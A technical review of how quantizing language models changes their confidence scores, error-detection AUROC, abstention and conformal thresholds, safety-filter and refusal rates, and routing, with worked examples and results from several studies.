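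Softmax would also produce a strong correlation here. Lotfi and colleagues measured the difference by KL divergence, which is about p(1 − p)d²/2 when the logit difference between two options changes by a small amount d. If d is 0.4, the divergence is about 0.020 at a probability of 0.50 and 0.004 at 0.95. If the logits changed equally for every token, ranking the tokens by KL divergence would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them by entropy.

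The uncertain tokens were often words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Numbers and formatting changed least. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 3-bit AWQ cut accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0%. The model reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 cases, up from 19. When Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 words like "Wait", these errors fell by up to 58%, which suggests that changes at uncertain tokens contribute to them.

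*ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead traces much of the harm to low-entropy tokens, where the original model was confident. The study tested reasoning models with weights, activations and stored context all in a 4-bit floating-point format. The top token changed mainly where the original model was uncertain, as the flip condition predicts. But when the original model chose the low-entropy tokens and the 4-bit model chose the rest, much of the lost accuracy returned. Having the original model choose the high-entropy tokens helped little.

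Their explanation is that reasoning models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. At a confident step, the top token stays the same after quantization, but the probability of the alternatives rises slightly, and a single wrong digit can ruin a solution. If the chance of a wrong token rises from 0.1% to 0.5% at each of 1,000 confident steps, the chance of at least one wrong token rises from 63% to 99%.

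Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the logits at either the most or the least certain quarter of steps, and noise at the most certain steps reduced accuracy far more. That test may exaggerate the difference, because they made the noise proportional to each logit and confident predictions tend to have larger logits. Sampling settings could matter too. Lotfi and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, so no other token could be chosen when the top one alone held more than 95%.

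Both studies found that the top token changes, or the probabilities diverge, mostly where the original model was uncertain. They used different number formats and tests, so they don't show which tokens cause most of the lost accuracy. If a model writes long answers, a tester who examines only the uncertain steps could miss small changes at confident steps that add up over thousands of tokens.

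## Checking that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

A confidence threshold is useful only if answers above it are right more often than answers below it. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example of constant confidence showed, so a tester also has to check whether, after quantization, right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Computing AUROC on six answers

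The usual measure of this ranking is error-detection AUROC. To compute it, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

In this made-up example, the original model and its quantized copy give the same six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Original confidence | Quantized confidence |
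|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | No | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 6 | No | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Four right answers and two wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. In the original model, the right answer has higher confidence in every pair except the one made of answers 4 and 5, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. In the copy, answers 1 and 2 rank above both wrong answers, but 3 and 4 rank below both, so AUROC is 4/8, or 0.5. Both models have 67% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, a service would return four answers from either model, but one of the original's four would be wrong, compared with two of the copy's.

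AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all of a model's confidences would leave its AUROC unchanged, but a 0.70 threshold would then reject every answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes similar language models, with high calibration error but confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones well. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found little or no correlation between expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC across 80 models, so a good result on one does not remove the need to test the other.

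Quantization also changes which questions a model answers correctly, and this can raise AUROC even as accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and one wrong answer, with confidence 0.60. Its AUROC is 2/3. If quantization turns the 0.55 answer into a wrong one with the same confidence, both remaining right answers have higher confidence than both wrong ones, and AUROC rises to 1. Uncertain answers are the most likely to change, so a tester should report accuracy alongside AUROC.

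Computing AUROC separately for each kind of question is also worthwhile. A pooled AUROC is higher when a model is more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. Khan and T, who ranked answers by the entropy of the option probabilities, report a pooled AUROC of 0.686 for the 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B, but 0.757 on easy science questions and only 0.568 on HellaSwag.

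### A constant confidence of 0.9

When a model gives every answer the same confidence, the problem shows up in AUROC even if it doesn't show up in ECE. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is zero. But all 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. At 16 bits, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. Its token probabilities had a worse ECE (0.053) but a much better AUROC (0.95). An operator who chose between these signals by ECE would pick stated confidence, which is nearly useless for catching errors.

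### Qwen2-VL-2B at 16 and 4 bits

Ferdous tested whether quantization weakens these signals, using 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels. The models received every photograph in its original form and with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, each at three levels of severity, for a total of 19 conditions and 1,900 replies per model. The 4-bit copy used NF4. Both versions always output the most probable token, and Ferdous prompted them for an answer on one line and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the next.

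The table gives averages over the conditions.

| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average error rate over all coverage levels | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Replies with a readable stated confidence | 99% | 64% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 5% to 20%. The third row averages the error rate as the system goes from answering only the questions it is most confident about to answering all of them. A random ranking would score about 0.096 for the original and about 0.112 for the copy, so the copy's token probabilities were still useful, but much less useful than the original's.

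The copy often replied with just the name of a food, which left 36% of its replies without a stated confidence. The small rise in the AUROC of stated confidence isn't evidence of improvement, because it can only reflect the replies that contained a number. A service that relied on stated confidence would first need a rule for handling replies without one.

These bare replies may also explain part of the fall in the AUROC of token probability. Ferdous averaged token probabilities over the answer alone when a reply followed the requested format, but over the whole reply when it was bare. In a bare reply, the first token of the food's name also competes with the word "Answer", which the prompt asked for, so its probability can be low even if the model clearly recognizes the food. Kim and Kang saw AUROC differ by 0.19 between two prompts without quantization, so a mixture of formats could have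 a large effect. Computing AUROC separately for the two kinds of reply would test this. Whatever the cause, a service that used this score with this prompt would still get the lower AUROC.

The small number of errors is another limitation. The accuracies imply about 182 wrong replies from the original and 213 from the copy. The darkest photographs account for about 40 of each, which leaves each of the other conditions with an average of eight to ten. Mittal and Mittal (2026) show in *Does the Ranking Hold?* how imprecise AUROC is with so few cases. They tested two 4-bit models on 200 trivia questions each, and the models got only 12 and 5 right. The 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. By contrast, Khan and T had 4,199 test questions, about half of them answered correctly, and their interval for the same small Qwen3 model was 0.667 to 0.698. AUROC's precision depends heavily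 on the size of the smaller group, right answers or wrong ones. A model that is 90% accurate needs about 2,000 questions to produce 200 errors.

Averaging over 19 conditions makes Ferdous's figures more reliable than a result from one condition, but less reliable than an average over 19 separate samples, because every condition uses the same 100 photographs. Ferdous also excluded conditions with too few errors to compute AUROC, so the two averages may not cover the same conditions. A drop of 0.15 is probably too large to be chance alone, but its size is uncertain, and it comes from one small model, one quantizer and one kind of question. The larger Qwen2-VL-7B reached an AUROC of 0.98 at 4 bits, so a model with 4-bit weights can still rank its answers well.

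Errors in automatic marking can also make a confidence ranking look bad. In Mittal and Mittal's tests, four confidence signals had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 on the trivia questions but 0.46 to 0.59 on a second question set, where the marking program appeared to accept many wrong answers. If a marking program wrongly rejects replies because quantization changed their format, the tester could mistake those errors for a loss of ranking. Ferdous avoided this problem by accepting a bare label as an answer.

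### Llama-3-8B across four subjects

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) examined whether quantization changes the subjects on which confidence is most reliable. The study compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 16 bits with a 5-bit copy on 3,000 trivia questions in four subjects. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and reported AUROC and the M-ratio, a measure borrowed from psychology.

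| Subject | Questions | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 847 | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.542 | 0.606 |
| History | 956 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.470 | 0.615 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.798 | 1.210 |
| Science | 616 | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.436 | 1.352 |

The subjects stayed in the same order when ranked by AUROC, but arts went from first at 16 bits to last at 5 bits when ranked by M-ratio. Cacioli concludes that quantization changes how the subjects rank on M-ratio but not how they rank on the underlying ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

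The ratio is meant to separate the quality of a model's confidence from the difficulty of the task:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

The denominator, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity, or how well a person or model tells two kinds of things apart, as the distance in standard deviations between the centers of two bell curves. Here it measures how well the model performs the task itself. The numerator, meta-d′, is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. A ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as the model's task performance would predict, and a lower ratio means it is less informative.

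The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is unstable when d′ is small. If meta-d′ is 0.5, a fall in d′ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the ratio from 1.00 to 1.25, while a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 raises it only from 0.25 to 0.26. Cacioli warns that the ratio is unreliable when d′ is below 0.5, and three of the eight values here are (science at both precisions and geography at 5 bits). It is also doubtful that d′ reflects how difficult these questions are. The 16-bit model got 69.6% of the science questions right and 66.8% of the history questions, yet its d′ was 0.461 for science and 0.722 for history.

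Cacioli attributes the reordering to changes in d′, but they explain only half of the change in arts. Between 5 and 16 bits, d′ fell from 0.891 to 0.559 and meta-d′ rose from 0.540 to 0.862, and each change multiplied the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ by about 1.6. But the AUROC for arts was lower at 16 bits, even though meta-d′ and AUROC are both supposed to reflect how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Estimation error could explain the conflict. When Cacioli compared two fine-tuned versions of the model on the science questions, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ ran from −0.46 to 0.42.

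The ranking of subjects by M-ratio also seems to depend on the questions, even at the same precision. Cacioli's earlier 5-bit measurement, on different trivia questions, gave science the lowest ratio of the four subjects, 0.788. On the 3,000 new questions, science had the highest ratio at 5 bits. (Elsewhere the paper describes arts as lowest in both samples, which contradicts the earlier result for science.) If changing the questions can reorder the subjects, their reordering between 5 and 16 bits is weak evidence that quantization affects the ratio.

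The rank correlations add little evidence because they compare only four subjects, and two unrelated rankings of four subjects match perfectly one time in 24. For the M-ratio, Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.00, but the printed ranks give −0.20. The ratios for history and arts differ by only 0.009 at 5 bits, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation to 0.40.

The unchanged AUROC order is also weaker evidence of stability than the perfect correlation suggests. At 16 bits, arts, history and geography are within 0.012 of each other, while each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so another sample could easily put them in a different order. Although the order stayed the same, AUROC was 0.039 lower for geography at 5 bits and 0.030 higher for arts. Some of this may be chance, because the models sampled their answers at random and Cacioli didn't run the 16-bit model twice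 for comparison. Cacioli also hadn't planned the comparison, but added it later to explain why a training experiment had failed. On average over the four subjects, AUROC was 0.666 at 16 bits and 0.657 at 5 bits, which suggests that this model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well after quantization.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

A simpler check compares the average confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones. Yang and colleagues report both for eight models on the six question sets where every question has an answer. The first GPTQ row uses random questions and answers as the quantization sample. The second uses uncertain questions, selected using the original model, mixed in equal parts with generic text and questions.

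| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.842 | 0.707 | 0.135 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.125 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, random questions | 0.806 | 0.682 | 0.125 |
| 4-bit GPTQ, half uncertain questions | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.124 |

The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank by about 8% in all three copies. With NF4, confidence fell slightly on right answers and rose slightly on wrong ones. With GPTQ and random questions, it fell by 3.6 points on right answers and 2.5 points on wrong ones. On the other three question sets, the gap fell from 0.113 to 0.112 with NF4 and to 0.105 with GPTQ and random questions.

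The gap can't replace AUROC, because it doesn't reflect how widely confidences vary around the two averages. Moving every confidence halfway toward 0.75 would halve the gap without changing the ranking. The gap can also grow even when separation doesn't improve. In Cacioli's failed training experiment, fine-tuning doubled the gap in average log-probability on science questions, from 0.076 to 0.152, while meta-d′ fell from 0.663 to 0.544.

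As a rough estimate, if the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width and AUROC is 0.71, shrinking the gap between their means by 8% without changing the widths lowers AUROC to about 0.70. If this approximation is fair, these copies lost little ranking ability on average, though individual models may have lost more.

### When to expect a loss of ranking

The clearest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who measured AUROC for option-letter probabilities at several precisions. In the last row, random noise of equal strength replaces the 4-bit rounding error. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

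| Weights | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy change | Qwen3-0.6B AUROC | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy change | Qwen3-1.7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 0.687 | – | 0.777 |
| 8-bit | −0.7 | 0.683 | −0.4 | 0.778 |
| 6-bit | +1.8 | 0.686 | +0.9 | 0.782 |
| 4-bit | −14.3 | 0.560 | −5.6 | 0.750 |
| 3-bit | −24.0 | 0.499 | −40.8 | 0.495 |
| 4-bit noise | −10.8 | 0.612 | −17.4 | 0.692 |

Quantizing to 8 or 6 bits hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. At 4 bits, AUROC fell by 0.127 in the smaller model and 0.027 in the larger one, and at 3 bits confidence was no better than chance. Within each model, the separation got worse as accuracy fell. One likely cause in the smaller model is its strong preference for option A after 4-bit rounding. When a model chooses an answer for its position, its confidence partly reflects that preference rather than whether the answer is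 right.

Disagreement between copies is another warning sign. Khan and T had lower-precision copies of Qwen3-0.6B score the 8-bit copy's answers, then tested how well those scores separated the right ones from the wrong ones. AUROC was 0.688 for a 6-bit copy that disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions, 0.550 for a 4-bit copy that disagreed on 50.6%, and 0.472 for a 3-bit copy that disagreed on 74.3%. Because these copies were scoring another copy's answers, the figures don't directly measure how well they would separate their own right answers from wrong ones.

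A simple model suggests why moderate errors do little harm. Suppose the margins of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC is 0.78, and quantization adds random errors to the margins without changing which answers are right. AUROC falls to about 0.77 if the errors have a quarter of the spread of the margins, and to about 0.75 if they have half. The ranking breaks down only when the errors are about as large as the differences in confidence between questions, or when they push answers in a consistent direction.

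Tao and colleagues also found modest losses when they compared Qwen3 models with 8-bit and 4-bit AWQ copies on difficult multiple-choice questions. AUROC and ECE generally worsened, typically by no more than 5%, and the effect was more noticeable in smaller models. However, the small models improved marginally when they stated their confidence as a number. The study excluded replies that broke the requested format, so it would have missed a failure like the one Ferdous found.

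Ferdous's result stands out because AUROC fell by 0.15 while accuracy fell by less than two points. It is better treated as a warning than as the typical effect of 4-bit weights until someone repeats the test with a larger sample of wrong answers and separates the two reply formats. If a model with 7 or 8 billion weights keeps nearly all of its accuracy at 4 bits, its confidence scores are more likely to become only slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A larger loss becomes more likely if the model is very small, accuracy falls by several points, the copy's answers often differ from the original's, or the copy starts to favor one option letter. When the copy also stops following the requested format, the tester should check the ranking even if accuracy has barely changed.

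## Testing abstention and other safeguards after quantization

A safeguard can fail after quantization even if the quantized model ranks its answers by confidence as well as the original did, because most safeguards compare each confidence score with a fixed threshold. To test the safeguard, an operator has to count how many questions the system answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

### Coverage and selective error

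Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective error is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = (answers at or above the threshold) / (all questions)

selective error = (wrong answers at or above the threshold) / (answers at or above the threshold)

*GLiDE* (2026), which introduces a small model for choosing among options, gives the same formulas but calls selective error "selective risk". Raising the threshold never increases coverage and usually lowers selective error.

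Suppose the original model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.90, and 540 of them are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.60, and 240 of them are right. With a threshold of 0.80, the system returns only the first 600 answers, 60 of which are wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective error is 10%. Quantization might shift the confidences without changing any answer, as in the two cases below.

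- Case A: every confidence falls, from 0.90 to 0.78 and from 0.60 to 0.55.
- Case B: 100 of the uncertain answers, 60 of them right, rise from 0.60 to 0.85, and the rest stay where they were.

| Measure | Original | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.092 | 0.025 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coverage | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| Wrong answers returned | 60 | 0 | 100 |
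| Selective error | 10% | undefined | 14.3% |

In Case A the system stops answering altogether, but the problem is easy to notice and fix. Setting the threshold to 0.70 returns the same 600 answers as before, with the same 60 errors. Case B has barely a quarter of Case A's calibration error, yet 40 more wrong answers reach users. AUROC doesn't detect these extra errors either. The 100 answers whose confidence rose are correct exactly as often as the 300 they now rank above, so the change puts as many pairs in the wrong order as in the right order.

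A new threshold of 0.88 would also fix Case B. But if confidence in the 100 answers had risen to 0.90, no threshold could separate them from the 600 for which that confidence was justified. The operator would then have to accept a selective error of 14.3% or have the model answer nothing.

Coverage alone can also hide the problem. Suppose that, in addition to the changes in Case B, confidence falls to 0.75 on 100 of the confident answers, 90 of which are right. Coverage returns to 60%, but selective error is now 15%, because the system has replaced those 100 answers with 100 less accurate ones. A tester should therefore count how many questions cross the threshold in each direction.

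### Judging whether a question has an answer

Yang and colleagues ran the closest published test of an abstention decision before and after quantization. They used 1,000 questions from SQuAD2, a reading test in which the passage does not always contain the answer. They gave the model the passage, the question and two options, "Answerable from the passage" and "Unanswerable from the passage", and took the option with the higher score as its choice. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.50 on the probability of "answerable". A service could use this judgment to decide whether to attempt an answer.

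The table compares 4-bit GPTQ copies of eight models with their originals. The answer rate is the share of questions that a model classifies as answerable, and the change is the average size of the shift in that rate, in percentage points. In the boundary-heavy sample, three quarters of the texts are questions on which the original model was uncertain.

| Quantization sample | Agreement, 8 models | Change in answer rate, 8 models | Agreement without Llama-3.2-1B | Change without Llama-3.2-1B |
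|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (WikiText) | 74.5% | 22.7 | at most 85.1% | at least 11.7 |
| Web text (C4) | 75.9% | 20.3 | at most 86.8% | at least 9.0 |
| Random questions | 82.7% | 13.5 | at most 94.5% | at least 1.2 |
| Boundary-heavy | 85.0% | 10.0 | 93.6% | 0.9 |

One model, Llama-3.2-1B, strongly affects these averages. With the boundary-heavy sample, the average change in answer rate falls from 10.0 points to 0.9 when Yang and colleagues leave it out. The averages with and without it imply that the quantized copy agreed with its original on only about 24% of the questions and that its answer rate moved by about 73 points. A service using it would have gone from attempting most questions to attempting few, or the reverse. Its implied agreement was low in all eight samples with both averages available, ranging from 13% to 24%, while the other seven models averaged between 91%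 and 94%.

Yang and colleagues don't give seven-model averages for the other three samples in the table, but upper limits can be calculated. Even if the Llama-3.2-1B copy made with Wikipedia text had disagreed with its original on every question, the other seven would average only 85.1% agreement. The boundary-heavy sample's advantage over both kinds of generic text therefore doesn't depend on Llama-3.2-1B, the extreme case. Its advantage over random questions might depend on that model, because the upper limit for random questions is 94.5%, slightly above the boundary-heavy figure.

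Comparing agreement with the answer rate also shows whether changes in opposite directions cancel out. With Wikipedia text, 25.5% of decisions changed and the answer rate moved by 22.7 points, so almost all the changes within each model must have gone in the same direction. In the seven models with the boundary-heavy sample, 6.4% of decisions changed but the answer rate moved by less than a point, so an operator who watched only the answer rate would miss these changes.

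Larger models can shift substantially too. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of "answerable" that the original model and its quantized copy gave to answerable questions. They measured the area between the two cumulative curves, which equals the average distance between the models' probabilities after sorting each set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the area was 0.331 with Wikipedia text and 0.059 with the boundary-heavy sample.

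The sample mattered much less for AWQ, with all four samples giving agreement between 84% and 86%. The AWQ copies made with Wikipedia text judged answerability most accurately, at 64.7% compared with 63.0% for those made with the boundary-heavy sample, although the boundary-heavy copies agreed slightly more often with the originals. A copy that agrees with the original repeats its mistakes as well as its correct decisions, so high agreement suits an operator who has already tested the original and wants the same behavior, not one who hopes to improve it.

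### A fixed threshold on degraded photographs

Ferdous also used the food photographs to test a fixed threshold on average token probability. Each model's threshold let it answer 90% of the 100 clean photographs, and Ferdous then applied the same threshold to the damaged versions. The table shows results for the most severe levels of low light and glare. Both models have 4-bit weights.

| Model | Photographs | Coverage | Selective error | Wrong answers per 100 photographs |
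|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Clean | 90% | 2% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Low light | 48% | 12% | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Glare | 65% | 18% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Clean | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Low light | 39% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Glare | 44% | 0% | 0 |

Both models became less confident on damaged photographs, as a confidence-based safeguard requires. But the smaller model's confidence did not fall far enough, and under glare nearly one in five of its returned answers was wrong. Ferdous concludes that only the larger model's threshold can be trusted after the images change. The evidence for the larger model is weaker than it looks, because 39 answers without an error are still compatible with a true selective error of about 7%.

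This test changes the photographs and keeps the precision fixed, so it does not show what happens when an operator reuses an original model's threshold on its quantized copy. The smaller model's 16-bit version ranked its answers much better and might have returned fewer errors under glare. Without its results in the same test, it is unclear how much of the problem came from quantization and how much from the model's size.

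### Why conformal thresholds need refitting

Some systems choose their threshold by split conformal prediction, which comes with a statistical guarantee. The model returns a set of options instead of one answer, and the operator decides how often the set must contain the right one. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) applies the method to multiple-choice tests. For a target of 90%, it can work as follows:

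1. Run the model on 999 questions with known answers, and for each one compute a score of 1 minus the true-answer confidence.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th. In general the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of questions and α is the tolerated miss rate.
3. For each new question, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

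If the 900th score is 0.70, the set includes every option with a probability of 0.30 or more. The system can answer when the set contains exactly one option and pass the question on otherwise.

The guarantee depends on the new question resembling the 999 and going through the same model. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 possible positions, so at least 90% of the time it lands in the first 900 and the set contains the right answer. Papers call this share "coverage", which is different from the share of questions that a system answers.

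Quantization breaks the symmetry because the 999 scores came from the original model and the new score comes from the quantized copy. Suppose the copy gives the correct option a score of at least 0.30, the old cutoff, on only 86% of questions. Its sets then omit the right answer 14% of the time instead of 10%. Refitting on the copy's own scores might lower the cutoff to 0.22 and restore 90% coverage. More sets would then hold two or more options, and the system would answer fewer questions.

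*Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves a version of both results for scores that a system compresses before sending them over a network. Recomputing the threshold from compressed scores keeps the full guarantee, while keeping the old threshold weakens it by a limited amount if few scores lie close to that threshold. The proofs assume that the model stays fixed, so they don't limit how much of the guarantee a 4-bit copy would lose with the old threshold. The argument for recomputing still applies to a 4-bit copy, since it only requires the fitting scores and the new scores to come from the same process.

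*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) has the right design for measuring the loss. It fits the cutoff on a model at 16 bits, 8 bits or NF4, then applies it at the same or a different setting, with the same questions and prompts. The settings also differ in temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, so a comparison meant to isolate quantization has to hold temperature constant.

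Even after refitting, the guarantee can fail for some kinds of questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) warns that it holds only on average and that performance can be systematically worse in the most safety-critical cases. For example, a quantized copy could meet a 90% target overall while reaching 95% on easy questions and only 70% on a small group of medical ones.

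### What refitting costs in coverage

Conformal risk control limits selective error directly. For each candidate threshold, the tester counts the errors among the answered questions and computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate. The tester then keeps the loosest threshold whose limit is within the error budget. This requires a safety margin, so with a budget of 10% and 95% confidence, 300 answered questions may include at most 21 errors rather than 30. At this budget and confidence level, no threshold can pass with fewer than 29 answered questions, even if every answer is right.

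*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* used this method to fit separate thresholds for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on ARC-Challenge, with a budget of 10%.

| Model | Accuracy, 16 → 4 bits | Coverage, 16 bits | Coverage, 8 bits | Coverage, 4 bits | Selective error, 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4 → 84.6 | 84.9 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 7.0 → 6.9 |
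| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4 → 79.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 61.8 | 6.7 → 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7 → 74.1 | 29.4 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 → 2.5 |

Average selective error stayed within the error budget at every precision, but quantization reduced coverage. Qwen and Llama lost 8 to 9 points of coverage at 4 bits, about three times their loss of accuracy. Gemma's accuracy fell by less than four points, but the share of questions it answered fell from 29% to 6%, which would make the system nearly useless. Its 16-bit version already had trouble meeting the budget, so it had little margin for further loss.

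The averages are more reassuring than the individual trials. Selective error exceeded the budget in 8% to 15% of 500 resampled trials, for the 16-bit models as well as the quantized ones, although the method aims for at most 5%. Noise in small test sets may account for part of the excess. The method also tries 100 thresholds on the same data and keeps the loosest one that passes, which raises the risk of accepting a bad threshold by chance.

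This experiment never applies the 16-bit threshold to a quantized copy, so it doesn't measure how many errors refitting prevented. A similar test reused a threshold across prompts. The threshold fitted with the default prompt gave Qwen3-4B a selective error of 20.3%, twice the allowed rate, when the prompt asked for reasoning. Refitting the threshold lowered the error to 6.7% but also reduced coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%.

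### A check that needs no answer key

Refitting usually requires questions with known answers. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* describes a check for search systems that doesn't need known answers, because it only tests whether the quantized copy's top result matches the original's. The same algebra applies to the logits of answer options.

The tester runs the original model and its quantized copy on a set of inputs and measures, for each input, how much quantization raised the logit of the copy's top option relative to any other option's. In the four-option example from the beginning, quantization raised A's logit by 0.3 and lowered B's by 0.2, so it favored A by 0.5. With 999 inputs and a tolerance of 5%, the cutoff is the 950th smallest of these amounts. In deployment, only the copy runs, and the system accepts an answer when its margin is at least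 the cutoff.

This works because an option can become the top answer only if quantization shifted the scores in its favor by more than its new margin. If the system accepts a changed answer, that shift must have exceeded the cutoff, which happens on at most 5% of inputs like those in the test. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the system accepts only half of them, up to 10% of the accepted answers could differ from the original model's. Accepted answers can also be wrong even when they match the original model's.

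### Content filters and refusals

Many chat services run a second model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) compares a compressed filter for mobile phones with the 16-bit Llama Guard 3-1B on an internal Meta test set. It reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags with the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe messages that the filter flags.

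In English, the small filter did slightly better on both measures, with F1 rising from 0.899 to 0.904 and false positives falling from 9.0% to 8.4%. But false positives rose from 1.2% to 7.2% in French and from 6.0% to 13.5% in German, where F1 hardly changed. The paper says the small filter is better on both measures in five of the eight non-English languages, but its table shows no improvement in false positives in any of them and an equal or higher F1 in only four.

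These figures don't isolate the effect of quantization, because Fedorov and colleagues also removed four of the model's 16 layers, shrank the others and trained the result to imitate a larger filter. The figures are still a good reason to test a quantized filter separately in every language it will handle, and to look at false positives and missed threats as well as F1.

*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) offers a cleaner but very small comparison. Llama Guard 3-8B caught 33 of 100 security threats and its 8-bit version caught 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

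Chat models also refuse harmful requests themselves, and quantization can make them do so more or less often. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit quantization lowered the refusal rate by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 4.4. But refusals rose by 9 to 10 points at 8 bits, and some individual labels depended on the order in which the software batched the prompts. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also measured two 4-bit shifts in opposite directions. It attributes the direction to the specific rounding error, not to a general effect of disturbing the weights by that amount. An operator therefore can't assume that any shift will be toward more refusals.

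None of these studies reports how a filter's probability of "unsafe" changed, so an operator who blocks messages above a chosen probability, say 0.30, needs to test that cutoff on the quantized filter.

### Routing to a larger model

A router answers easy questions with a small model and sends the rest to a larger one, so a shift in confidence changes the cost as well as the error rate. Suppose the large model costs ten times as much per question as the small one. In the worked example, the original model sends 40% of questions to the large model, for an average cost of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units. Case A sends all of them and costs 11 units. Case B costs only 4, but its additional errors may offset the saving.

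Khan and T tested a quantized router, with an 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B as the small model and Qwen3-1.7B as the larger one. The small model got 49.6% of all questions right and 62.3% of the half it was most certain about, measured by entropy. Asking each question again with the options in a different order gave a better signal and raised accuracy on the most certain half to 66.2%, but it required a second full run of the small model. When the comparison included this extra computation, routing by the original entropy worked better, because the saved computation could be used to send more questions to the larger model.

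They did not route with the 16-bit small model, so their results don't show whether quantization changed which questions went to the larger one. The effect is probably small at 8 bits, since the ranking of this model's answers changed little in Khan and colleagues' tests. There appear to be no published measurements of how 4-bit quantization changes a router's costs or errors at a fixed threshold.

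### Hallucination detectors

Some detectors identify made-up answers using a model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained simple classifiers on these values in 4-bit NF4 models. The best reached an AUROC of 0.998 on HaluEval-QA, a set of question-answer pairs labeled as truthful or hallucinated. Such a detector can therefore work very well on a 4-bit model when trained on that model.

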